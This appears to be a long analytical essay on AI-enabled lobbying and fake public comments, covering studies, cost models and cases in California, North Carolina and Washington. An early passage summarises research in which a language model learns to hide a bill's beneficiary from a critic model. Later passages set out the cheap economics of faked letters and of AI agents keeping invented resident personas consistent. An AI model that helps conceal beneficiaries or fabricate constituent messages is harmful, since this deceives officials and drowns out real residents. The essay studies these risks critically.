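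A microlegislation system would also need to hide who benefits. *Deception in Reinforced Autonomous Agents* (Dogra, Pillutla and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a simulation with two language models. The "lobbyist" model received a summary of a real congressional bill and a description of a company, and had to propose amendments that would help the company without revealing who benefits. The "critic" model then ranked 4 to 12 companies by how much each would gain. If it ranked the right company first, it explained why, and the lobbyist model used the explanation to write a less obvious version. Each company had up to three rounds, and the experiment covered about 4,400 pairs of bills and companies.

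On the first drafts, the critics identified the right company 43 to 84 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 8 to 25 percent for guessing. After two rounds of revision, identification rates fell by 14 to 42 percentage points. The largest model tested had both the highest initial rate and the steepest fall, from 84 percent to about 41. Its revised amendments still preserved 84 percent of the intended benefits to the hidden company, down from 96 percent. The experiment measured whether models could fool other models and did not test whether human legislators would have missed the beneficiary.

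### Finding the persuadable official

Five people vote on the staircase rule, so a lobbyist would save effort by finding out which of them is undecided. Some of the evidence is public, such as past votes, committee seats and donations, and the behaviour of professional lobbyists is also useful. *What do campaign contributions buy?* found that health care lobbyists were significantly more likely to give their personal money to members of the committees drafting the 2009 reform than to other members, or than to the same members at other times. Software could learn from patterns like this which officials the professionals considered important, without access to their private conversations.

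In an earlier essay for Schneier on Security, Sanders and Schneier went further and imagined a system that would find the outside group that most affects a legislator's public positions and calculate how large a donation would influence that group. Current products instead forecast whether a bill will pass. A lobbyist who sees a forecast that a bill will fail by one vote still doesn't know which opponent might switch or what she would want in return, which a councillor, for example, may have told only a neighbour.

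Lobbyists who know whom to approach also need access to them. McKay's *The Effect of Lobbyist Fundraising on Legislators*, another study of the 2009 reform, found that lobbyists who hosted fundraisers for members of the committee were four times more likely than other lobbyists to have their requests introduced as amendments. Members may ask the best-connected lobbyists to host, so the fundraisers may not explain the whole difference. But whether the money or the connections matter more, a lobbyist who has neither is still at a disadvantage, even with better software.

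### The cost of 20,000 letters

Writing to officials is where AI's effect on labour is easiest to calculate. The cost of a letter campaign is

C = F + n(w + i + d)

where C is the total cost, F is the fixed cost of planning and software, and n is the number of letters. The other terms are costs per letter: w for writing it, i for obtaining a real person's name and consent, and d for delivering it.

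Suppose a campaign wants 20,000 letters that are all different. A writer who earns $20 an hour and spends ten minutes on each would cost $3.33 a letter, or about $66,700 in total. A language model would need about 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) per letter, or six million for all of them, which would cost $60 at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens.

This comparison overstates the saving for most campaigns, because few ever paid for 20,000 separate letters. An organiser could write one form letter in ten minutes for $3.33 and copy it. AI adds variety and tailoring. For $60, every letter can mention the sender's street or the official's last vote, and none needs to repeat the kind of stock sentences that revealed the Microsoft letters as coordinated in 2001. How much that variety is worth depends on whether officials treat such letters differently from form letters, which the cost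 figures don't measure.

Cheaper writing does little to reduce the cost of getting people's real consent. Suppose a caller earning $20 an hour finds two residents an hour who listen to the argument and agree to sign. Then i is $10, which is not a high estimate, since a consultant quoted $25 to $75 for each citizen's letter in 2001. A dishonest organiser could instead use people's names without asking, for perhaps 50 cents each, which is about what the broadband industry's 2017 campaign paid for each fake comment. The table leaves out fixed costs and assumes that sending an email is free.

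| How the campaign gets 20,000 letters | Writing | Names and consent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People write separate letters, senders agree | $66,700 | $200,000 | $266,700 |
| AI writes separate letters, senders agree | $60 | $200,000 | $200,060 |
| One form letter, senders agree | $3 | $200,000 | $200,003 |
| People write separate letters, nobody asks the senders | $66,700 | $10,000 | $76,700 |
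| AI writes separate letters, nobody asks the senders | $60 | $10,000 | $10,060 |
| One form letter, nobody asks the senders | $3 | $10,000 | $10,003 |

On these assumptions, AI cuts the cost of a campaign of varied letters by 25 percent if the organiser gets residents' consent and by 87 percent if she doesn't. A campaign with consent cost about three and a half times as much as one without it before AI, and costs about 20 times as much with AI. The organiser therefore has a stronger financial reason to skip getting consent, which contractors were already faking in 2009 and 2017. These figures exclude fines and the damage if the fraud is exposed. AI systems that make phone calls might also reduce the cost of getting consent by replacing human callers, but the campaign would still have to find residents who answer, listen and agree.

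### Paying somebody to check the drafts

The $60 price leaves out the cost of having someone read the letters before they go out. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, studied a more cautious arrangement for social media propaganda, in which a model drafts posts and a person approves them. He based his estimates on reported pay and quotas at Russian operations. Workers there earned $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and wrote 5 to 25 posts an hour, which gives a cost of 6 cents to $1.91 per post, with an average of 44 cents. A commercial model could write a post for less than a quarter of a cent.

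Whether a model with a human reviewer saves money depends on α, how many times faster a person can review a draft than write a post, and p, the proportion of drafts that are usable. A reviewer reads 1/p drafts on average to find a usable one, and the model's fee is tiny, so AI saves money when α is greater than about 1/p. If reviewing is four times as fast as writing, for example, AI saves money once more than a quarter of its drafts are usable. Musser ran 10,000 combinations of plausible values, and the average break-even point was also 25 percent. When three-quarters of the drafts were usable, the cost of producing posts fell by about two-thirds, saving roughly $3 million on ten million posts.

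The same method gives a more realistic figure for the letters when it includes human review. Suppose a reviewer earning $20 an hour spends two minutes on each draft and keeps three out of four. The reviewer would have to read about 26,700 drafts, which would take 889 hours and cost about $17,800, and the model's fee would be $80. The campaign would still save 73 percent on writing, but it would spend about 300 times the $60 estimate, almost all of it on wages. An organiser who trusts the model enough to skip the review saves those wages and also avoids employing the one person who would have read every letter and could later testify about them.

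Musser's model covers only the cost of writing posts. He warned that running a large network of fake accounts may cost more than producing the posts. Similarly, names and consent cost more than writing in five of the six rows of the table above. The posts he modeled were also much shorter than letters to officials and did not need to come from real constituents.

He found that companies could do little to raise propagandists' costs by detecting misuse and closing accounts, as long as the propagandists could switch to a freely downloadable model. If that model was 90 percent as good, even ideal monitoring would add less than $250,000 to the cost of ten million posts, or 2.5 cents per post.

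### Answering replies

Nay's test and Musser's cost model covered only the first message, but an official who takes a letter seriously may write back. AI agents can already read and answer email. For a trade association writing under its own name, the difficulty is that an answer commits it to a position. If a councillor asks whether the property owners would accept a staircase rule for new buildings only, a model can write a fluent reply either way, but the owners have to decide which answer they want. If they leave that decision to the agent, it is setting their position, not just helping them lobby.

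Replies are more dangerous to a campaign that uses real residents' names, because the official may contact the real person, as Minnesota's attorney general did with the Microsoft letters in 2001. An operator could avoid this by giving each supposed resident an email account that the agent controls. The agent would then have to keep hundreds of invented lives consistent, so that someone who mentioned two children in her first letter still had two in her third, but it could do this more easily than a team of temporary workers. The official's staff can use the same tools. KMUW found that no rule in Kansas stops lawmakers from using chatbots to answer constituents' emails, so an entire correspondence could take place without a person reading either side. To check whether the residents are real, an official could call them at a number from the voter roll or invite them to speak at the council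 meeting.

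## Can officials recognise AI-written messages, and are they swayed?

People are poor at telling from a message's text alone whether a machine wrote it, and this was already true of the models available in 2019 and 2020. Whether the message changes a decision depends partly on what the official wants from it. A lawyer at a federal agency is looking for arguments and evidence, while a town councillor may mainly want to know how many voters are angry.

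### The Idaho comments of 2019

In 2019 Idaho asked the federal government for permission to impose work-reporting requirements on people covered by Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The agency that oversees Medicaid collected comments on the request through a public website. In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, Max Weiss describes submitting more than half of them from an old laptop.

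Weiss took 18,896 comments about similar proposals in 17 other states, replaced the names of those states' cities and governors with Idaho's, and used the comments to further train the smallest version of GPT-2, a free language model from OpenAI. The model wrote 179,034 comments, of which he read 2,082 and kept the 1,001 that seemed coherent and relevant. A short program submitted these at random intervals over four days. After 897 comments the website blocked his laptop, so the program sent the other 104 through internet addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt. By the end of the comment period the site had received 1,810 comments, 55 percent of them his. He then told the agency what he had done, and it agreed to disregard his comments. He estimated that anyone could repeat the exercise for less than $100.

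To test whether people could detect the model's comments, Weiss recruited 198 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. He kept the 108 who correctly classified at least five of six easy examples. Each of them then judged 20 comments drawn from a set of 100, half written by the model and half submitted by other people. They were right 49.6 percent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. They labelled 69 percent of the model's comments and 67 percent of the other comments as human.

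The test had several limits. Weiss had discarded about half of the comments he read, so the result shows what a weak model could do with a person selecting its best output. His judges were members of the public who spent an average of 13.5 seconds on each short comment. Agency staff who read all the comments on a proposal might notice patterns that aren't visible in a single comment, such as hundreds of submissions from one internet address.

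The judges also mistook a third of the human comments for machine-written ones, apparently because of typing errors, bad grammar or stray capitals. One of these comments began with "Insert Comment Here", probably left over from an advocacy group's template. An official who tried to screen out AI by instinct could wrongly dismiss real constituents who write badly.

Many of the fake comments made arguments that courts had accepted when they struck down similar requirements in other states, for example that the rules would cause people to lose coverage. An argument like this is equally sound whoever writes it. Other comments invented evidence that could mislead an agency, including an account from a supposed social worker with more than 35 years' experience in Idaho.

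### Emails to state legislators

In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested machine-written mail on state legislators, as they describe in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. They asked undergraduates to write left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes, then used the letters to train GPT-3, the successor to Weiss's model, to write similar ones. A program sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 legislators, or four to five each. Students had written half of the emails and GPT-3 the other half, according to The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*.

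Kreps and Kriner compared reply rates, reasoning that a busy office would not answer an obviously robotic message. Across all six issues, the rates for human and machine emails differed by only about 2 percentage points. The rates were nearly identical for guns and health care. Machine-written emails about education got slightly more replies than the students' emails, though the difference could have been due to chance. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, the reply rate for machine emails was about 4 points lower.

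Some legislators noticed mistakes in the emails. In one, "Rebecca Johnson" described herself as a single father. GPT-3 also had trouble staying on one side of an argument, particularly when it wrote against gun control. The researchers advised offices to look for such contradictions and for letters that contained no details about the district. Newer models make fewer of these errors, and an organiser can easily add local details such as a street name. But legislators also had less reason to be suspicious in 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released. The 2020 reply rates are therefore an uncertain guide to how an office would treat such mail now.

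The students argued assigned sides of each issue, so the experiment compared AI-written letters with other manufactured letters rather than with sincere constituent mail. Legislators' offices answered both kinds at similar rates, which suggests that the deception already worked without AI and that AI mostly replaced the students' labour.

Getting a reply is also much easier than changing a vote. Offices answer people they disagree with, often with standard text that a staff member sends without consulting the legislator. For an email to change a vote, someone has to count it or pass on its argument, the legislator has to be open to persuasion, and the message has to outweigh pressure from her party, donors and other constituents. Kreps and Kriner measured only replies. Their emails also took both sides of every issue, so they were not a campaign for a particular result.

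Researchers could test directly whether such messages sway legislators by sending letters on one side of a pending bill to a random selection of them and comparing their votes with everyone else's. But this would mean interfering with a real law. Weiss withdrew his comments to avoid that kind of interference, and researchers who are unwilling to risk it have to rely on less direct evidence.

### What agencies do with mass comments

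The best evidence on the effect of comment volume comes from federal agencies, which have to explain in writing how they dealt with comments. As Weiss notes, the Supreme Court held in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) that an agency must consider and respond to significant comments. Under an earlier case, *Vermont Yankee*, an agency faces legal trouble for ignoring a comment only if the comment is material enough. An agency can therefore answer an argument once, whether one person or 100,000 people made it.

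In *Lost in the Flood*, Balla, Beck and colleagues examined how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) followed these rules. They collected 1,049 mass comment campaigns on 22 regulations that the agency proposed and completed between 2012 and January 2017. They compared these with a sample of 417 separate comments from companies and other organisations, which usually contained more legal or technical detail.

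The researchers first counted how often the EPA mentioned each campaign and each organisation's comment in its published responses. It mentioned about four-fifths of each at least once. But it mentioned organisations' comments 14 times on average, and campaigns only three times. It mentioned one electricity company's comment on a wastewater rule 154 times.

They then checked whether the final regulation gave commenters what they had asked for. They compared the proposed and final versions on five points: how many businesses the rule covered, how many activities or substances it regulated, how strict its limits were, when it took effect, and how much monitoring it required. On average, the final rule matched organisations' requests on 42 percent of the relevant points and campaigns' requests on 26 percent. The number of copies was almost unrelated to either the number of mentions or the final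 outcome (both correlations were 0.01, where 1 is a perfect relationship). Half of the campaigns had no more than 285 copies, but the average was 8,083 because a few were very large.

The gap between 42 and 26 percent may have more to do with who was commenting than with whether they used a campaign. Companies facing regulation wrote most of the organisations' comments, while groups that wanted stricter rules ran most of the campaigns. Prasad's *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns* counts 411 campaigns by environmental groups and 198 by industry. Industry's campaigns got what they asked for on 39 percent of points, compared with 16 percent for campaigns by groups seeking stricter rules. Once Balla and colleagues accounted for the type of sponsor, the difference between campaigns and individual organisations' comments was no longer statistically significant. The measure was also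 cruder for campaigns, because they often asked for a stricter rule without saying how.

The figures also don't establish that any comment caused a change, because the agency may already have been planning it, or may have been responding to a court ruling or a call from the White House. The study covers one agency under President Obama, and Balla and colleagues cite cases elsewhere in which volume seems to have mattered. In 2014, for example, the FCC proposed letting internet providers sell faster access, but changed the rule after mass campaigns opposed the idea. The National Park Service, by contrast, allowed jet skis on some of its waters without addressing the overwhelming number of comments against them.

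Detailed comments often fail too. *When Will They Listen*, a study of regulations with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues that commenters raised. (The EPA figure is the same by coincidence; the two studies counted different things.) More than half of the requests for clearer wording succeeded, but requests to change the policy itself succeeded significantly less often.

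### Why better writing could matter more than volume

Thousands of AI-written letters repeating the same objection may therefore be worth little more than one to a campaign aimed at an agency. *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking*, by a law professor, argues that the alarm about fake comments is overwrought because it misunderstands what the comment process is for. Febrizio (January 2023) similarly predicted that ChatGPT was unlikely to create new problems for the process, given agencies' existing safeguards and practices.

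Their argument is strong against the worry that fake comments will win a vote, since no vote takes place, but weaker against the worry that they will take up staff time. The EPA posts a single example of each mass campaign, which is practical because the copies are nearly identical. If a model words every comment differently, staff have to read far more of them to learn that they all make the same point. And if each comment also contains a different statistic or personal story, staff may have to check which are true and material.

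*Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022) treats the three problems in its title separately, which helps to show where AI makes a difference. In a mass campaign, sincere people can all sign the same text. A computer-generated comment can come from a company that openly uses AI. A malattributed comment, sent in the name of someone who never agreed to it, can be written entirely by a person. AI most clearly affects an agency's work when it produces many distinct comments that are detailed enough to need an answer.

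Marcum and Paine calculate that the number of comments to agencies published on the main federal website rose from about 46,000 a year in 2000–2007 to 1.52 million a year in 2016–2025. A few heavily contested proposals account for much of the total. The increase began well before ChatGPT, so it isn't by itself evidence of AI-written campaigns.

AI could influence agencies more by helping people write the detailed comments that agencies take seriously. A campaign that once sent two angry sentences could send ten pages on the costs of compliance. Balla and colleagues found some sign that length helps a little. They estimated that the EPA would mention a typical campaign letter of 190 words twice and one of 1,273 words four times. But they used length as a proxy for useful information, and a model can write a long comment that contains none.

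### When volume counts as public opinion

Elected officials are freer to act on how many people support or oppose a measure. A legislator can oppose a bill simply because her voters dislike it, without publishing an answer to their arguments. Kreps and Kriner explain that politicians have long used mail to judge public opinion because writing a letter takes effort. Someone who spends an evening on one probably cares about the issue, and many such people may remember it when they next vote.

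Agency heads also cite comment counts to politicians. In 2015 the EPA's administrator, Gina McCarthy, told the Senate that her agency had received over a million comments on a proposed clean water rule and that 87.1 percent supported it. About 90 percent of the comments had come through mass campaigns, many of them run by environmental groups. The count had little legal force, but it was useful in a hearing. The broadband industry similarly hoped its 2017 comments would give the FCC's chairman political cover.

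Cheap letters weaken this signal even if nobody can identify a fake. Suppose a councillor begins by thinking it equally likely that most residents oppose the staircase rule or that they don't. She expects a flood of 600 emails 60 percent of the time if they do oppose it. If they don't, a flood would have to be manufactured, which is expensive, so she expects one only 5 percent of the time. When the emails arrive, the chance that residents really oppose the rule is

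0.60 / (0.60 + 0.05) = 92 percent

Now suppose that AI makes fake campaigns cheap enough for a flood to arrive 40 percent of the time when residents don't oppose the rule. The chance becomes

0.60 / (0.60 + 0.40) = 60 percent

She now learns little from the same emails. If she doesn't realise that faking them has become easier, she will still be 92 percent sure and may be badly misled. If she does realise it, she will rightly give the emails less weight, but residents who wrote their own will lose influence too. A builder who can get a private meeting with her would lose much less influence.

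Kreps and Kriner suggest that officials use district polls and more frequent town meetings to get better evidence of what voters think. A state legislator might be able to afford a poll, but a small town council probably couldn't, and people who attend meetings tend to be unusually interested in the subject. Officials may also lack the time to examine their mail. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) concerns draft bills, but its observation that AI increases the amount of text while the number of experts stays much the same also applies to letters.

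Observers can seldom tell how much the number of messages influenced a real decision. The Southern California air board rejected its pollution rules after the flood of AI-generated comments, but its members also heard from lobbyists, businesses and one another.

### Can AI change an official's mind?

An official who ignores the number of letters might still find one of them convincing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive comparison of AI and skilled human persuaders. It covers four experiments with 6,923 members of the public and 18,978 online conversations. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

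In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with either an AI system or a person, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which it was. A comparison group chatted with AI about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinions relative to that comparison group, and how much further AI moved them.

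| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Opinion shift, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, received about eight hours' pay for research, and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for coaching, where they practised against the AI system and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Coaching reduced the AI's lead, measured within each experiment, from 6.0 points to 4.1, but the debaters' own performance improved so little that the change could have been due to chance.

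AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers restricted AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The restriction also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Groups that made more claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants were almost entirely unable to tell which persuaders were giving them false information.

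In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Relative to the comparison group, AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence. The experiment measured real behaviour, but giving away part of a small bonus is a much easier decision than voting against one's party.

The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted people from the first three experiments again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. This fading is less reassuring for a council vote than for an election campaign lasting months, since a message that arrives on the afternoon of the vote needs to work for only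 a few hours.

These results probably carry over poorly to an official's inbox. The participants were paid, and the median conversation lasted 14 minutes, whereas a councillor can delete an email after one line. Human persuaders also had to compose their replies during the conversation, because the researchers had disabled copying and pasting. A lobbyist can spend a week on a briefing paper before sending it, so AI's speed would give it much less of an advantage. Lobbyists and officials often know each other too, while the people in the experiments were strangers to one another. Officials may also have staff to check claims and opponents who will point out false ones. AI's lead was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 among those who knew less.

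The same research suggests that tailoring each letter to its recipient may add less than lobbyists hope. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews conflicting results. Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, but an earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues found only small effects, with factual detail mattering more. Even if personalising letters doesn't help, lobbyists could still benefit from identifying which councillor is undecided and writing to her.

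Telling officials that AI wrote a message may not make them less likely to be persuaded by its argument. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive. The label would help officials more if they were treating the message as evidence that a voter cared enough to write.

The findings apply more directly to the residents. An organiser could have AI talk to thousands of people and ask those it convinces to contact the council. Their names and opinions would be real, so a councillor who phoned them to check would find nothing wrong, even if none of them knew who had paid for the conversation. But convincing people is easier than getting them to act. Hackenburg and colleagues note earlier evidence that the fact-heavy conversations best at changing opinions are less effective at producing political action.

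## What has happened in actual policy disputes?

Since 2025, officials in California, North Carolina and Washington State have received large numbers of messages that some of the named senders said they had not sent. News coverage has often blamed AI, and companies that advertise AI tools delivered many of the messages, but nobody has publicly shown that a language model wrote them. There is stronger evidence that some campaigns used people's names without permission.

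### The Southern California gas appliance rules

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Its staff spent nearly two years preparing two rules to cut smog-forming nitrogen oxides from gas furnaces and water heaters. Takemura explains in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the rules would have encouraged manufacturers to raise electric heat pumps to 30 percent of heater sales by 2027 and 90 percent by 2036. Manufacturers would also have paid $50 to $500 for each gas appliance they sold, and would probably have passed the fee on to buyers. The agency estimated that the rules would save about 2,500 lives and $25 billion in health costs.

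In June 2025 the agency's board voted 7 to 5 against the rules and sent them back to a committee. It had received more than 20,000 emails opposing them, whereas most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments.

In a sponsored interview in Campaigns & Elections, *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*, public affairs consultant Matt Klink took credit for the emails. He had hired CiviClick, a Washington, DC, company that sells what it calls an AI-powered platform for grassroots campaigns. Its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said in the same interview that the company contacted more than half a million people in the region from its own database. That is one email to the agency for every 25 people contacted. Clevinger described a six-month struggle that was "grueling work at times", and credited Klink with raising enough money and starting early. If his account is accurate,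 the campaign still needed considerable time and money.

Klink ran two rounds of emails, because the agency amended the rules halfway through and its staff objected that people were commenting on the old version. He said the second round produced three times as many emails as the first. If the total of 20,000 covers both rounds, they produced about 5,000 and 15,000 emails, and anyone who wrote in both is counted twice. Klink also told the magazine that one of the rules covered air conditioners, but both were about heating. If residents heard the same description, some sincere opponents were objecting to something the agency had not proposed.

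### Who paid, and did the senders agree?

Klink did not answer the Los Angeles Times when it asked who had paid for the campaign and how much it cost. He runs his own firm and is also a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm with more than 100 clients. One of them is Sempra, which owns the Southern California Gas Company, a public opponent of the rules. California Strategies also represents landlords and other energy groups. Sempra's link to Klink is a good reason to ask whether it paid for the campaign, but doesn't show that it did. The public knows that Klink ran the campaign, because he advertised it, but doesn't know who the principal was.

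The agency's staff became suspicious of the emails after examining their language and metadata, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Several emails under different people's names came from the same CiviClick address. Another email thanked Wayne Nastri, the agency's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Neither detail proves forgery, since a platform could send many willing people's messages from one address, and a real resident could misunderstand Nastri's position.

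Staff then contacted 172 of the named senders to ask whether they had sent or authorised the emails. Only five replied, of whom two confirmed their emails and three said they knew nothing about theirs. The agency said five replies were too few to draw a conclusion about the whole batch. Clevinger suggested that the three might have forgotten, since nearly a year had passed.

QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), a copy of a Fast Company article, reports that a campaigner from the Sierra Club, an environmental group, reached four other people on the list, who all said they had sent nothing. The Sierra Club supported the rules, so this check was not independent, but its result agreed with the agency's. CiviClick denies sending any email without consent. Records of how each sender agreed could help settle the dispute, but Clevinger said confidentiality agreements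 prevented him from explaining how the company identified and contacted people.

### Did AI write the emails?

The first reports suggested that AI had written the letters. After publication, Clevinger contacted the Los Angeles Times to say that AI did not write this campaign's letters, although other clients were using CiviClick's AI writing tool. According to Fast Company, the tool asks a person questions, such as how a tax increase would affect their budget, and turns the answers into an email. The company also uses AI to predict who is likely to respond to a campaign.

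One reason to doubt the denial is that Clevinger had already boasted about the emails' variety. He told Campaigns & Elections that most platforms push standard form letters, but that this campaign sent personalised messages with "individual storytelling", which resembles what the AI tool does. However, Microsoft's supporters produced varied letters by hand in 2001, so variety is weak evidence of AI. The air district did not conclude that AI had written the comments. CiviClick's own records of how it produced the emails would be much better evidence than the company's denial or its critics' suspicions.

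### Did the emails decide the vote?

Klink told Campaigns & Elections that CiviClick's work "made the ultimate difference", and Clevinger said they had won by one vote, though a single switch would only have produced a six-to-six tie. Both men were advertising their services in a sponsored article, so they had reason to exaggerate. Agency insiders, who had no such reason, told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision, but this doesn't establish that the emails changed the outcome.

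When reporters later asked Klink about the emails, he gave them a smaller role, calling them part of a larger effort in which almost 40 local governments, almost 100 business and community groups and a Democratic candidate for governor opposed the rules. Takemura reports that the gas company and its allies had encouraged mayors to testify and pass resolutions. This could have mattered a great deal, since some board members are local elected officials. Janet Nguyen, a board member who voted no, said the rules would penalise people by raising the cost of appliances, an argument she could have heard from any of these opponents. The public evidence does not show how the board would have voted without the emails.

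Several people have called for a criminal investigation. Mary Nichols, a former chair of California's state air board, argued in the Los Angeles Times that prosecutors should find out who paid, where the names came from and whether anyone committed fraud or identity theft. In March 2026, 22 state and local elected officials asked the attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate this campaign and a similar one in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). That month, Takemura found that no formal investigation had begun. The Los Angeles Times mentioned no charges when it covered the subject again after legislators passed SB 1159, a bill that the case partly prompted.

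### The Bay Area emails

The Bay Area campaign also opposed air quality rules, but its organiser is known. The Common Sense Coalition, a project of the business group Bay Area Council, sent comments through Speak4, a platform that advertises custom letters written by AI. Sierra Club (2026) points out that the council's members include Chevron, Phillips 66 and an oil industry association. Their membership does not show that any of them paid for the comments or knew about them.

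Ten people told reporters for the San Francisco Chronicle's *‘This was forged’* that they had not written the messages attributed to them. Nichols describes the campaign as dozens of comments, so ten denials are a substantial share. In Southern California, by contrast, the agency and the Sierra Club together found seven denials among more than 20,000 emails, but they reached only nine people. The Los Angeles Times reports that the group that ran the Bay Area campaign denies using AI. The local air district may stop accepting comments by email and use a website instead.

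### The North Carolina pipeline emails

In North Carolina, officials knew which company a mass email campaign was meant to help, and the campaign seems to have annoyed them. Williams, an energy company, wanted to add 24 miles of pipe alongside an existing gas pipeline near Winston-Salem. From early July 2025, the seven commissioners of Forsyth County received emails supporting the project. *How mass emails eroded support for a North Carolina pipeline* (Soraghan, 2025) reports that Commissioner Dan Besse estimated there were 1,000 to 1,500. The messages were nearly identical, some arrived at 3 a.m., and one came from an address beginning with "sexdemon".

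Besse and the board's Republican chair, Don Martin, wrote back, which few recipients of mass mail do. Martin said the people who answered "didn't know who Transco was" (the pipeline) and wanted to know why he was emailing them.

The companies gave conflicting explanations. A Williams spokesperson said that residents had sent the messages themselves from a web page, after a chance to check the draft, and might have forgotten. But Mike Atchie, who handles community relations for Williams, told the commissioners that the company had asked unnamed "groups" to contact them. He said the senders had opted in, but when Besse asked whether they had agreed to this particular message, Atchie said they had done so "on a holistic basis of energy infrastructure". On his account, people who had once expressed support for reliable energy could have their names put on letters about a pipeline they had never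 heard of.

CiviClick delivered these emails too. Clevinger said that a third company, which he couldn't name, had used the platform on behalf of Williams. He told Soraghan that CiviClick "does not run campaigns for anyone" and compared himself to an airline executive being asked about an in-flight film. But in the Campaigns & Elections interview, he had said that CiviClick contacted half a million Californians from its own database. CiviClick may offer different services to different clients, but its chief executive did not describe its role consistently.

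There is no public evidence that AI wrote the messages. *A fossil fuel company attempted to fake a grassroots movement* (Carolina Political Review, 2025) notes that CiviClick markets an AI message generator, but sending the same letter 1,000 times does not require a language model.

In late August the four Republicans and three Democrats on the board voted unanimously for a resolution saying federal regulators should deny the permit unless safety and environmental concerns were resolved. The county has little or no power over the pipeline, and Soraghan expected federal approval anyway. Besse said the "sloppiness" of the emails had not caused the board's vote but had not helped, and that it made him wonder how carefully Williams would maintain the pipe. Opponents had also been organising for months, and neighbouring Guilford County had passed a milder resolution in June, before the emails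 began.

### The sign-ins against Washington's millionaires tax

Washington State's legislature lets people register a position for or against a bill through an online form. They give a name and contact details and can add written testimony, but nobody appears to check whether the details are true. In February 2026, more than 100,000 people appeared to register against a proposed 9.9 percent tax on personal income above $1 million, the most opposition the system had ever recorded. Washington Senate Republicans credited "an effective grassroots call to action" in *Income tax sets another state record for most unpopular bill*.

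Some of the entries were false. State Senator Victoria Hunt, who co-sponsored the bill, found that somebody had signed her in against it. So did Derek Kilmer, a former congressman, and Adam Glickman, a union official whose name was added at 4:32 a.m. The Spokesman-Review's *State senator, former congressman among those who allege fraudulent opposition* (2026) reports that Invest in Washington Now, a group that supports the tax, said it had confirmed more than 100 impersonations and counted 37,824 duplicates across the Senate and House hearings. Washington House Democrats' *Finance Chair April Berg on Public Comment Manipulation on the Millionaire’s Tax* (2026) reports that Berg, the Democrat who chaired the House committee, confirmed that an early review had found potentially tens of thousands of fraudulent or duplicate entries.

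Not all duplicates are fraudulent. Two people can share a name, and a supporter who isn't sure the form worked may submit it again. John Braun, the Senate's Republican leader, said both sides had duplicates, which were a small share of the total.

Unmitigated Risk's blog post *The Data Doesn't Support the Narrative* (2026) tested this by downloading all 123,289 records available on the evening before the House hearing. Counting each name once and removing names that appeared only overnight left about 90,000 opponents and 9,100 supporters. The post also found irregularities on both sides. About 2,800 opponents' names appeared only at night, and 934 entries supporting the tax arrived in five hours early one morning with no repeated names.

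The count shows that duplicates don't explain the ten-to-one margin. It doesn't establish how many of the 90,000 were impersonations, because the author treated any name that appeared during the day as legitimate, and forged names could have been submitted then too. His evidence of fraud among supporters is also weaker than he suggests. He thought it suspicious that most of the overnight names never appeared in the daytime, but most people have no reason to sign in twice.

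Several reports attributed the sign-ins to bots or AI. Wilson (2026), in *Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments*, wrote that the campaign appeared to be the first driven by an AI-backed system. GeekWire's *Group alleges fake sign-ins used to pad apparent opposition* reports that Invest in Washington Now cited as evidence many duplicate names that arrived within seconds of each other. This suggests automation, but an ordinary program could have done it, as one did in the net neutrality case of 2017. The legislature's page uses a CAPTCHA, a test meant to stop such programs, but the blog post notes that workers abroad will solve CAPTCHAs by hand for $1 to $3 per 1,000 submissions.

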